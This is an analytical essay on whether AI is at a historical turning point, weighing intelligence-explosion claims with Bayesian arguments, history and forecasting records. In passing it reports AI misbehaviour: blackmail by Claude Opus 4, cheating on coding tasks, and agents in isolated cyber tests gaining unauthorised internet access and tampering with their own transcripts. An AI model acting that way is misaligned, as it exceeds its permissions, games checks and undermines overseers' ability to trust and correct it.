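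The driver presumably knows about the canyon from a map or a road sign, but nothing in the metaphor corresponds to either. A sceptic who thinks the car is crossing a wide plain will therefore reject the first premise, and the argument is circular when used against him. It is fair to use it against Amodei, who already believes that the edge is close and disagrees only about the speed.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) also assumes that the danger is near. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. He argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States needs an international deal. His disagreement with the essay he is answering is serious, but both start from the premise that the danger is near, and a reader who follows only their exchange could easily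 mistake that premise for a finding.

Whether a statement about the present is true can depend on what happens later. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, but nobody could have known that at the time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes one AI leader as saying "We are in the Singularity", but also reports that the industry has yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement. People still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. The remark may turn out to be right, but only if AI later takes over those tasks too, so any evidence for it must show that AI will do so.

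### When the "if" disappears

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, contains a careful conditional argument:

1. AI that could replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.
2. Development at that speed would bring severe challenges, including the risk of an AI takeover.
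3. Therefore, if such AI arrives, people will have to deal with those challenges very quickly.

A sceptic can accept this whole argument because it doesn't say when AI of this kind will arrive. It supports a turning-point claim only with the added premise that such AI will arrive within a stated period. Suppose that premise has a 30% probability of being true and that, if it is true, the present has an 80% probability of being decisive. The argument then gives the turning point a probability of 24%, though someone who forgets that the 80% depends on the premise will believe it is 80%.

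*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides "transformationalists", people who expect AI to remake society, into a weak and a strong camp. Bostrom, in the weak camp, wrote in 2009 that a future beyond present humanity would require current technological trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but neither was certain. Vinge, in the strong camp, thought people could be surer that the singularity would come than of the process that would produce it. Fisher and Severini argue that writers who profess the weak view often drop its conditions and reason as if they held the strong one.

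People who believe that AI will transform society have a reason to race to build it first, and the race speeds up development. The belief helps to bring about what it predicts, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. This is a causal loop, not circular reasoning, but it does affect the evidence. If companies spend heavily because their executives expect a turning point, their spending shows what the executives believe but is much weaker evidence that they are right.

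### Evidence that fits the theory

In the same article, Axios writes that frontier models are starting to automate research, make original discoveries and show forms of autonomy "associated with the early stages of an intelligence explosion". A reader could turn this into an argument:

1. In its early stages, an intelligence explosion would bring automated research, original discoveries and autonomous behaviour.
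2. The models of 2026 show all three.
3. Therefore an intelligence explosion is in its early stages.

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the association in the first premise comes entirely from the theory. The second premise would also be true if AI took over the routine parts of research and then levelled off. Calling these facts "early stages" is circular, because doing so assumes that later stages will follow. The facts may still be evidence, but only if they are more likely under the claim than under its rival.

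Suppose, to use invented figures, that benchmark scores have a 95% chance of rising next year if AI is at a turning point and a 90% chance if progress is ordinary. The scores rise. The Bayes factor is

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

and a prior of 12% becomes 12.6%. Reaching even odds would take about 37 such observations, all independent of one another. Benchmark scores are far from independent, since one better model can raise ten of them in a week.

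If the scores had not risen, the Bayes factor would have been 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5, and the probability would have fallen from 12% to 6.4%. When nearly everyone else made the same prediction, its success raises a theory's probability only a little, but its failure can lower that probability a good deal.

The result also depends on which rival prediction is used for comparison. Against someone who expected AI to plateau and gave rising scores only a 20% chance, the same observation has a Bayes factor of 4.75. Rising scores therefore give believers real evidence against people who predicted a plateau, but almost none against people who expected steady progress.

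Selection weakens the evidence further. Laboratories publish thousands of results each year, so a writer can find three striking ones whether or not a turning point is near. The existence of three such results therefore has a Bayes factor of about 1. Chan and colleagues reduce this problem by also reporting failures. They note that GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced humans can do in hours or days, and that good benchmark results sometimes do not make anyone more productive. Listing indicators with dates in advance would reduce the problem more.

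### The window that is always closing

Chan and colleagues also supply a test case for the complaint that believers count every outcome as support. In outline, they argue:

1. There is a coherent path to an explosion that is consistent with the existing evidence, and the threshold is probably getting close.
2. An explosion could cause extreme harm, and it would move too fast for normal policymaking.
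3. Therefore governments should prepare now.

Governments are advised to prepare whether the threshold is far away, which leaves them time, or near, which means they should hurry. Giving the same advice in both cases looks suspicious but is often reasonable. A homeowner can sensibly buy fire insurance without knowing whether a fire is more likely this year or in ten years.

The argument does need an unstated premise, that the burden of preparing is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Chan and colleagues first propose that companies report how far they have automated their research. That burden is small, and the argument for it seems sound. A complete halt such as Häggström wants would be a far greater burden, so justifying it requires a much higher probability of disaster than "consistent with the existing evidence" can establish. A wet street is consistent with rain, but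 it is weak evidence of rain if the council washes the street every morning. Chan and colleagues report that they have no direct evidence on whether long training runs would hold an explosion back, and no data on which research tasks will resist automation, so an explosion is consistent with the evidence on those points partly because there is so little of it.

Beliefs follow a stricter rule than advice. Before an observation, a person's probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

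P(claim) = P(claim | scores rise) × P(scores rise) + P(claim | no rise) × P(no rise)

With the invented figures above, this gives 12% ≈ 12.6% × 90.6% + 6.4% × 9.4%. If one result raises the probability, the other must lower it. Someone who treats fast progress in 2026 as evidence that the decisive moment has come must therefore treat slow progress in 2027 as evidence that it hasn't. They can keep recommending the same preparations, but they should be less confident that the moment is close.

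### The charge of unfalsifiability

A claim is unfalsifiable if no observation could count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems built with anything like current training methods will acquire alien preferences and, once more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

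Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems as well as superintelligent ones, because predictions about superintelligent AI alone cannot be checked in time. They do not demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. They note that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, since companies train their models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

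In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour by existing models, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". If these cases support the theory of alien drives, then by the averaging rule above, a record without any such cases would have to weaken it, even if only slightly.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this misbehaviour is distinctly human. They note that Hitler was a person, and argue that a theory of "human drives" explains the examples better. But humans have flattered, cheated, blackmailed and murdered one another throughout history, so it is hard to name a misdeed that this theory would rule out, which makes it nearly as hard to refute as the theory it is meant to replace.

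*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply by S.K., offers a better kind of example. GPT-4o developed a persona that was obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about them on Reddit, and S.K. sees the same quirk in two Claude models. Few humans have this drive, so the behaviour is more probable if AI systems acquire alien preferences than if they copy ours. However, a fondness for spirals is still very far from showing that AI would cause human extinction.

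S.K. also replies that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by acting on them today. If that is right, the absence of plots is about equally probable under both theories, and Barnett and colleagues can't use it as strong evidence either. S.K. adds that human drives would not be reassuring, because aligning an AI that had them might be as hard as stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis. Nick Laing made a similar point in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and called the book's evidence weak but meaningful. Another commenter replied that anyone who argues from human-like drives has to defend a separate claim, because Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about alien drives.

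The part of this dispute closest to turning-point claims is about the gap Yudkowsky and Soares see between "before" and "after". They argue that engineers can test their safety methods before AI is able to defeat humanity, but that after this point the methods must work the first time, because a failure would be final. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can see and correct problems. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, a company improves its models step by step, fails to notice that one generation has acquired the wrong goals because nobody can read its reasoning, and then builds a more dangerous successor. The scenario shows that people won't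 necessarily catch faults just because progress is gradual, but since it is fiction, it isn't evidence of how likely they are to miss them.

Events since the essay appeared provide better evidence. Barnett and colleagues wrote that models had become dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, but Chan and colleagues report that recent generations have become harder to oversee. They add details about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cyber tests to complete in isolation, and the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is more likely if control gets harder as AI gets more capable, so it counts against the trend Barnett and colleagues describe. It is much weaker evidence for extinction, because people discovered the attack and could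 respond to it, as Barnett and colleagues would expect in the middle stage.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related objection to P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his figure by repeating the calculation, but there are no records of civilisations that built superintelligence from which to calculate P(doom). AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers a similar objection by pointing to nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16% and 40%, and there is no agreed way to calculate it. Yet few people would conclude that governments should ignore nuclear war. This is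 a good reason not to dismiss a risk because its probability is disputed, but it doesn't support any particular estimate.

### Sixty quiet years

Sceptics have to pass the same test. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, offers a common argument for continuity:

1. In the sixty years since Good's argument, nobody has observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement, despite enormous investment.
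2. Therefore we should lower our probability of a catastrophe from superintelligence in the near future.

How much the years without an intelligence explosion should change our views depends on which theories we are comparing. Suppose someone believed in 1965 that an explosion had a 2% chance of starting in any given year. On that theory, the probability of sixty years without one is 0.98<sup>60</sup>, or about 30%. If explosions were impossible, the probability would be 100%. Sixty years without an explosion therefore reduce the odds of the 2% theory, relative to the theory that explosions are impossible, to less than a third of what they were.

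But most believers hold that an explosion can start only after AI can do most AI research. On that theory, too, the years before AI could do any research were certain to be quiet. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, so sixty quiet years are no more informative than six would be. Similarly, a pan of water can sit still for five minutes and then boil, so a cook can learn more from its temperature than from how long it has gone without bubbling.

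El Louadi also tries to measure whether AI is improving itself, but his method can't detect it. His chart of AI progress from 2012 to 2025 shows a smooth line for loss, which is a model's prediction error, with no bend that would suggest self-improvement. He explains that he calculated these losses rather than measuring them. He took the growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, and converted it into predicted losses using a scaling law, a formula in which error falls smoothly as compute grows. The line can therefore bend only if companies change how fast they add compute. It could not have shown a sudden contribution from AI itself, so its smoothness is no evidence that there was none. The argument is circular in the same sense as Häggström's, but its hidden premise favours the sceptical side.

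El Louadi's other chart shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He reads this as a sign of diminishing returns. However, MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains of 16 points a year had to end soon whether or not AI was improving itself.

He is more convincing when he argues that an explosion should reduce the human effort and computing power needed for each further improvement, whereas both kept rising through 2025. That is strong evidence against anyone who said in 2025 that the takeoff had started, as Altman did. It is weak evidence against Chan and colleagues, who place the threshold in the future and would also expect the effort and computing power needed to have risen before it.

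The absence of a sudden jump has the same limitation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay presents AI as a "normal technology", expect automation to play a gradually larger role in AI research, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. AI Futures Project, which expects an intelligence explosion, agrees that there will be no such moment. It compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away. Both sides predict a continuous curve and disagree about how steep it will become, so seeing a continuous curve can't decide between them.

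El Louadi also sorts dangers into "observable" and "speculative" risks, and counts recursive self-improvement as speculative because nobody has observed it. By that standard, any unprecedented event would be speculative until it happened. AI Futures Project recalls a similar dispute in March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. The "growthers" extrapolated the rising case numbers, while the "base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes were rare and that trends seldom last. The base-raters' assumption was reasonable, but within weeks people could check it against the case numbers. AI Futures Project concedes that other alarms, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

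### Two views of how technology changes

Fisher and Severini think the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly about the philosophy of history. They say believers and sceptics disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame a prediction should cover, and what path technology follows over the long run. A person's answers to these questions shape how she interprets each new result.

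Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked at Google, holds that every technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, and that a newer technology then takes over with a steeper curve, so overall progress stays exponential. His law fits a technology that keeps improving as well as one that stalls, since a stall counts as the end of one S-curve before the next begins, so neither outcome can test it. Observers can test his date for the singularity, the mid-2040s. The historian Henry Adams also made a prediction with a date more than a century ago. He extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that the pace of technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

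AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and the resulting models to be so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. As a reply to people who doubt the loop will happen, this assumes the point in dispute. The group seems aware of this, because it refers readers to its separate forecasts of when the loop will start and how fast it will run, and its case depends on those forecasts.

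The paradigms also lead the two sides to read the same facts differently. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly engineers could expand each round of testing. They conclude that AI will learn slowly wherever mistakes are costly. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data current AI needs, which may change. Neither example shows whether it will, but researchers could find out by measuring how much data successive models need to learn the same skill.

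Narayanan and Kapoor also make an assumption. They write that because they reject a fast takeoff, they see no need to imagine the world beyond the stage they describe. AI Futures Project complains that it could not get them to give a probability and a date for transformative AI. It guesses that they mean 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the gap between early industry and electricity. An undated forecast of continuity is as hard to refute as an undated turning-point claim. But the two sceptics do make some testable predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

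Fisher and Severini go too far when they call these disagreements subjective. Chan and colleagues list measurements that would settle some of them, including how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. Outsiders who can't see these figures fall back on their general views of history. Some of the dispute will also be settled by time. If no loop has started by the late 2030s, AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the timing, whatever its paradigm.

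## Have people recognised turning points while living through them?

If only time can settle part of the dispute, it matters how well people in the past judged their own period. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that anyone's ability to do this is limited. His main example was the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", which he called a narrative sentence. *Knowledge and Narrative* (Van den Akker, 2025) explains that such a sentence refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. It is true only if the later event also happens.

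Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who writes down everything at the moment it occurs, including what goes on in people's minds. In 1618 she could record that Protestant nobles had thrown the emperor's officials out of a window in Prague. She could also record that a war was starting, but not that it was the Thirty Years War, because that depended on what happened up to 1648.

### Has "the takeoff" started?

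Altman's sentence "the takeoff has started" could describe a process under way or the beginning, in 2025, of an event that ends in superintelligence. Danto allowed his Chronicler to describe actions in progress, and Haddock's *Danto's Dialectic* shows why this is a real concession. A woman can be writing a book even if writer's block stops her from ever finishing it, and a tree can be falling even if someone catches it. On the first reading, Altman meant that AI was helping with AI research, and helping more each year, which a witness in June 2025 could know. On the second, nobody can know that he is right until superintelligence arrives. His phrase "event horizon" suggests the second reading, since it implies that nothing later will reverse the process.

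Of the four propositions, someone living through the period can check pace and part of feedback, namely how much research AI did last month. They cannot observe whether the improvement will sustain itself, and they cannot check leverage at all.

Someone living through a period can still make a forecast about it. Van den Akker points out that a reader in 1965 might have had some evidence that Danto's book would become a classic, though different from the evidence that the book had become one by 1985. "This is the decisive period" is also a forecast, even though it is in the present tense, so it needs a probability and a date.

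People can also sense that something important is happening and be wrong about what it is. After the allied powers met at Chaumont in 1814, the British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, saw "a great moral change coming in Europe" and the principles of freedom in full operation. The historian Glenda Sluga, whom van den Akker quotes, thinks the meeting mattered as a step towards the modern international order. Castlereagh was right that Chaumont was important, but a policy based on his reasons would have prepared for the wrong changes.

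Danto went further and denied that anyone can have historical knowledge of the future. Haddock finds two arguments for this claim and thinks neither proves it. One depends on the controversial view that statements about the future are not yet true or false. The other is that a belief about the future isn't knowledge if somebody could easily make it false. Haddock accepts a version of the second argument but thinks it applies only to a limited range of beliefs. Warnings about AI often fall within that range. Hinton wanted members of Congress to act when he told them they had about a year, and if they do act, what he fears may not happen. It is much harder for any one person to make a forecast of global chip production false.

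*What did Danto show?* (2026) argues that Danto's point is correct but has almost no practical importance, because everyone already knows that a confirmed explanation must wait for the facts. It also shows that the point applies outside history. When a population of animals splits in two, no biologist can say whether a new species has begun to form until many generations later. The paper distinguishes such cases from those in which the facts are already available but observers lack the concept they need to recognise them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and missed the scored rocks and moraines all around them, because neither was thinking about glaciers.

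The distinction matters more for AI than the paper's verdict suggests, because it determines whether more data would help. If an AI company has an unpublished figure for how much faster its research has become, publishing it would answer the question. If researchers, like Darwin, are looking for the wrong thing, they need a better measure. But if the outcome depends on laws and inventions that don't exist yet, disclosure in 2026 can't settle it.

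### Two million diplomatic cables

Danto's argument leaves open how often contemporaries guess correctly. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied this using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, the department's historians had chosen 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official published record of American foreign policy. The researchers examined whether the people who wrote the cables could have predicted that choice.

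The diplomats never rated their cables for historical importance, so the researchers built a score from 22 labels attached to each cable. A secrecy classification raised the score, as did the code word "Cherokee", which marked a cable for the president or the secretary of state. Labels for routine administration lowered it. Two historians who knew the period set the weights, and the team admits the score is an imperfect proxy for what contemporaries thought. A diplomat might also mark a cable as urgent because it needed an answer by morning, without thinking it historically important.

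Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables were about the most important events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. When the researchers mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others, the score separated the two groups well. It reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.67 for calling every cable historic. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the important cables and avoiding false alarms. On the full collection, where unimportant cables outnumbered important ones by 1,132 to 1, F1 fell to 0.05.

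The historians chose 168 of the 321,654 cables from 1979, which gives the prior probability for Bayes' rule. At its best cut-off, the score flagged 770 cables as historic, and 17 of those were among the 168, which gives the posterior probability.

P(flag if chosen) = 17/168 ≈ 10.1%

P(flag if not chosen) = 753/321,486 ≈ 0.23%

Bayes factor ≈ 43

A Bayes factor of 43 is strong evidence by most standards. But the prior probability that a cable was historic was about 1 in 1,900, so a flagged cable had only a 2.2% chance of being historic. The diplomats' judgement was far better than chance, but about 98% of their alarms were false because historic cables were so rare.

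The score missed 151 of the 168 cables that historians later chose, so the absence of a flag reduced the odds that a cable was historic by only about 10%. Contemporaries' inattention to something is therefore very weak evidence that it is unimportant. One of the cables historians chose was a brief, unclassified administrative message, part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Scholars now see it as an important moment in the history of gay rights.

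Risi and colleagues then tried to build something closer to Danto's Chronicler, a machine-learning model that used the text of the cables and thousands of other features. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and tested it on those from 1979. It flagged 200 cables and got 27 right (13.5%). Almost half of the 173 false alarms were about the same subjects as its correct choices, and historians would not print every cable about one negotiation, so its true performance was probably better. But the model was trained on earlier choices by the same historians, and nobody judging the first technology of its type has comparable examples to learn from.

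Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". The study supports him for everyday events, but it can't supply a probability for AI, because the result depends heavily on how many things might be decisive. Even well-informed excitement about AI is probably mistaken if AI is one of two million candidates, but excitement with the same Bayes factor would probably be justified if it is one of a dozen.

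### How long confirmation takes

Some turning points have an official date. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions begin and end. The peak is the month in which the economy stops growing, and the trough is the month in which it stops shrinking. The next table shows the delays between peaks or troughs and their announcement, calculated from NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*.

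| Peak | Months until announced | Trough | Months until announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 9 | March 1991 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 12 | June 2009 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 15 |

The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates US recessions takes an average of about 7 months to announce a peak in the economy and 15 to announce a trough. In April 1991 and again in June 2020, it announced the start of a recession that had already ended. Its quickest decision was the one in 2020, after the pandemic had suddenly closed much of the economy.

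The delay is partly due to caution. NBER defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, so nobody can properly identify one in its first weeks. Statistics also take time to compile, as the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* notes. Businesses and workers often notice trouble well before the committee does, but some of the trouble they notice never becomes a recession.

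A change in the long-run trend is harder to see than a recession. American productivity, the output from an hour of work, began to grow faster in the mid-1990s. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), the economists James Kahn and Robert Rich warned that such a shift can go unrecognised for years because short-term swings hide it. They built a model that could detect a change within a year or two, but they designed it after the 1990s acceleration was well known. Productivity growth slowed again from about 2005, so even people who had correctly identified the change could not have assumed it would last.

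In September 2026, Amodei claimed that there had been a break around that summer. If the break happened in July 2026 and AI researchers took as long to confirm it as the recession committee takes to confirm a turning point, they would do so between November 2026 and April 2028. This is only an illustration, because the committee has an agreed definition and several monthly data series, and AI researchers have neither. But it suggests that Amodei spoke before careful measurement could have supported his claim. He might reply that waiting until 2028 could be fatal, but that is a reason to act early, not evidence of a break.

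Altman's claim was 15 months old in September 2026, when Chan and colleagues judged that automation had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. The recession committee confirmed ten of its twelve turning points within 15 months, so his claim is old enough for a stricter test. He was right when he wrote it if he meant only that AI was helping researchers, but if he meant that a self-sustaining explosion was under way, the best evidence by September 2026 was still against him.

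### A turning point that people recognised

People sometimes recognise turning points as they happen. When the Berlin Wall fell, people could see at the time that it was important. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI, since scientists recognised their importance before any had been built. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. By August 1939 Albert Einstein had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about a kilogram of one kind of uranium might be enough for a bomb. The real amount was dozens of times larger, but an aircraft could still carry it.

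Scientists working on the atomic bomb also foresaw some of its political consequences. In June 1945, before the first test, a group led by James Franck warned that using the bomb without notice would start an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. But many people in the 1940s also expected either a world government or another world war within a generation, and neither happened.

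The physicists succeeded largely because they had a mechanism they could calculate. A splitting nucleus releases neutrons, which split more nuclei, and the physicists could estimate from laboratory measurements roughly how much uranium the chain reaction required. The explosion Chan and colleagues describe also has a threshold, but nobody can yet calculate it from measured quantities. A test on one morning in July 1945 also showed that the bomb worked, whereas researchers may argue for years over whether AI has passed a threshold.

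Nuclear weapons come to mind as an example because the forecast was right. Others who understood the physics got it wrong, including Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus but in 1933 dismissed hopes of power from the atom as "moonshine". The case proves that experts can recognise a turning point early, but we can learn little from it about how often they do.

### Seventy years of dates for AI

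The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In the same year, Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Both deadlines passed without such machines. Vinge was more careful in 1993, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

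Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cite work by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh showing that predictions of when AI will arrive tend to cluster "in 25 years or so", regardless of when they are made. Such predictions provide almost no information, because forecasters would make them whether AI was near or far. They are also safe for forecasters to make, because the forecasters will probably have retired before anyone can check.

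The polls that Müller and Bostrom collected are less uniform than this pattern suggests.

| Poll | What they had to date | Answers | State of the forecast in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level | 1% said 10 years, 17% said 20, 19% said 50, 25% said longer | The 10-year and 20-year answers were wrong |
| 2006, 123 participants in a Dartmouth anniversary conference | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | 5% within 10 years, 41% after more than 50, 41% never | The 10-year answer was wrong, the others are open |
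| 2009, 21 participants in a conference on general AI | Even chance of passing the school exam of a nine-year-old | 2030 | AI got there years early |
| 2011, 35 participants in a conference on machine intelligence | Even chance of human-level AI | 2050 | Open |
| 2012–13, 170 respondents from four groups | Even chance of AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | Open |

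In a 2006 poll, 82% of those who answered expected to wait more than half a century or for ever, far longer than "25 years or so". The clustering may therefore reflect the views of people who publish predictions more than those of the field as a whole. Poll results also depend on who replies. In the largest poll, 65% of the enthusiasts invited from conferences on general AI responded, compared with 29% of the hundred most cited researchers. The median date was 2040 among the enthusiasts and 2050 among the most cited researchers.

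The median respondent in that poll also gave a 10% chance that AI could carry out most professions by 2022. It couldn't, but this doesn't make the forecast wrong, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. We need many such forecasts to judge their accuracy, and most of the other forecast dates haven't arrived yet.

Experts have also underestimated AI progress. The 2009 respondents were optimists about AI, yet they thought a machine would not have an even chance of passing a nine-year-old's exam until 2030. By 2023 GPT-4 was doing well on university entrance tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave it 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced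 such a result in July 2025. In 2026 the institute again concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert had substantially underestimated progress.

The Olympiad result favours the experts over the superforecasters by a Bayes factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. It should lead a reader to give more weight to forecasters who expected faster progress. But it is one striking result among many possible ones, and winning a gold medal in mathematics is very different from doing most human jobs.

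### A scenario with its own timetable

*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it describes events month by month. The group later compared the first months of the scenario with what had happened and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later estimates were 75% and 70–90%.

A pace below 100% stretches the timetable:

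actual waiting time = predicted waiting time / pace

If the scenario places a milestone in April 2027, 24 months after publication, then at 65% of the predicted pace it would arrive after 37 months, in about May 2028. At 75% it would arrive in December 2027, and at 90% by about July 2027. The forecast was too fast on all three estimates, but its error on this milestone would be between a few months and about a year, while Simon's error is already more than forty years.

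This calculation assumes that the pace stays constant, which is doubtful in a scenario about acceleration. Most of the dramatic events in *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up its own development, and the 2025 chapters cover the period before that happens. A group can predict ordinary progress quite well for a year and still be wrong about the feedback it expects to follow. The group also graded its own work, though it reported a result that counted against its timetable.

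### What base rate does the record support?

Counting past failed claims does not give a reliable probability that the next one is true. Under the rule of succession, the next claim has a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures in a row, so someone who counts only Simon and Good gets 25%, while someone with a list of a hundred failed predictions gets about 1%. The rule treats each claim as an independent trial, but many of these forecasters read one another and made the same mistake about the same machines.

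The list is also a biased sample. Writers quote Simon because his forecast was bold and wrong, and they rarely quote the 50 people at Dartmouth in 2006 who answered "never". MacAskill's suspicion that every generation finds itself important rests on examples like Li Si, which people remember for similar reasons. Nobody seems to have made a fair count, which would need all the claims that experts made in, say, 1975 about computers, nuclear fusion and genetic engineering, including those that turned out to be right.

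Even a complete list of past forecasts would mislead readers about the most extreme claims. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. An unbroken run of failed extinction forecasts is therefore weaker evidence against a new one than a similar run of failed recession forecasts would be against a new forecast of recession.

Past forecasts have erred in different directions depending on what they predicted. Recent forecasts of test scores mostly underestimated the pace of progress, with *AI 2027* as a mild exception. Forecasts that machines would soon do all human work have so far been too early whenever their dates have passed. Both errors can occur together because a model can pass an exam years earlier than expected and still be unable to do the job the exam prepares people for. Past false alarms are therefore little reason to doubt a prediction that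 AI will soon beat a particular benchmark. But a prediction that AI will remake society by 2030 is of the kind that has failed before, so it needs evidence that Simon did not have.

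## How much of the evidence is independent of those who make the claim?

Believers in 2026 can point to a company where machines write most of the code, which Simon could not do. But the companies that sell those machines supply much of the evidence, and the researchers who interpret it often work together. Under Bayes' rule, two pieces of evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 each have a combined factor of 100 only if they are independent. If the second just repeats the first, the combined factor is still 10.

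Sometimes the people making a claim also produced the measurement behind it, so the evidence is not independent of them. Anthropic, for example, measures the share of its code that its model Claude writes.

Evidence can also overlap because several forecasts use the same data. Anthropic suggests that in 2027 AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks, and Chan and colleagues mention extrapolations to months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both forecasts extend a series of task lengths measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. If METR's tasks turn out to be unlike real work, both forecasts lose their support. This kind of overlap can be hard to see in a reading list. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists Anthropic's June report and a critique of Anthropic's productivity figure by the researcher Ryan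 Greenblatt. Greenblatt's reasoning is his own, but he applies it to a figure that comes from Anthropic.

Finally, experts who share colleagues and sources are likely to make the same mistakes.

### What are 22 signatures worth?

Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity, all equally reliably. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent estimates:

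effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, they count as

22 / (1 + 21 × 0.5) = 22 / 11.5 ≈ 1.9

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.1 they would count as about 7. However many people sign, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 when the correlation is 0.5. The 80,000 Hours list includes a statement on pacing AI signed by more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies. At the same correlation, their signatures would be worth 2.0 opinions, hardly more than the 22.

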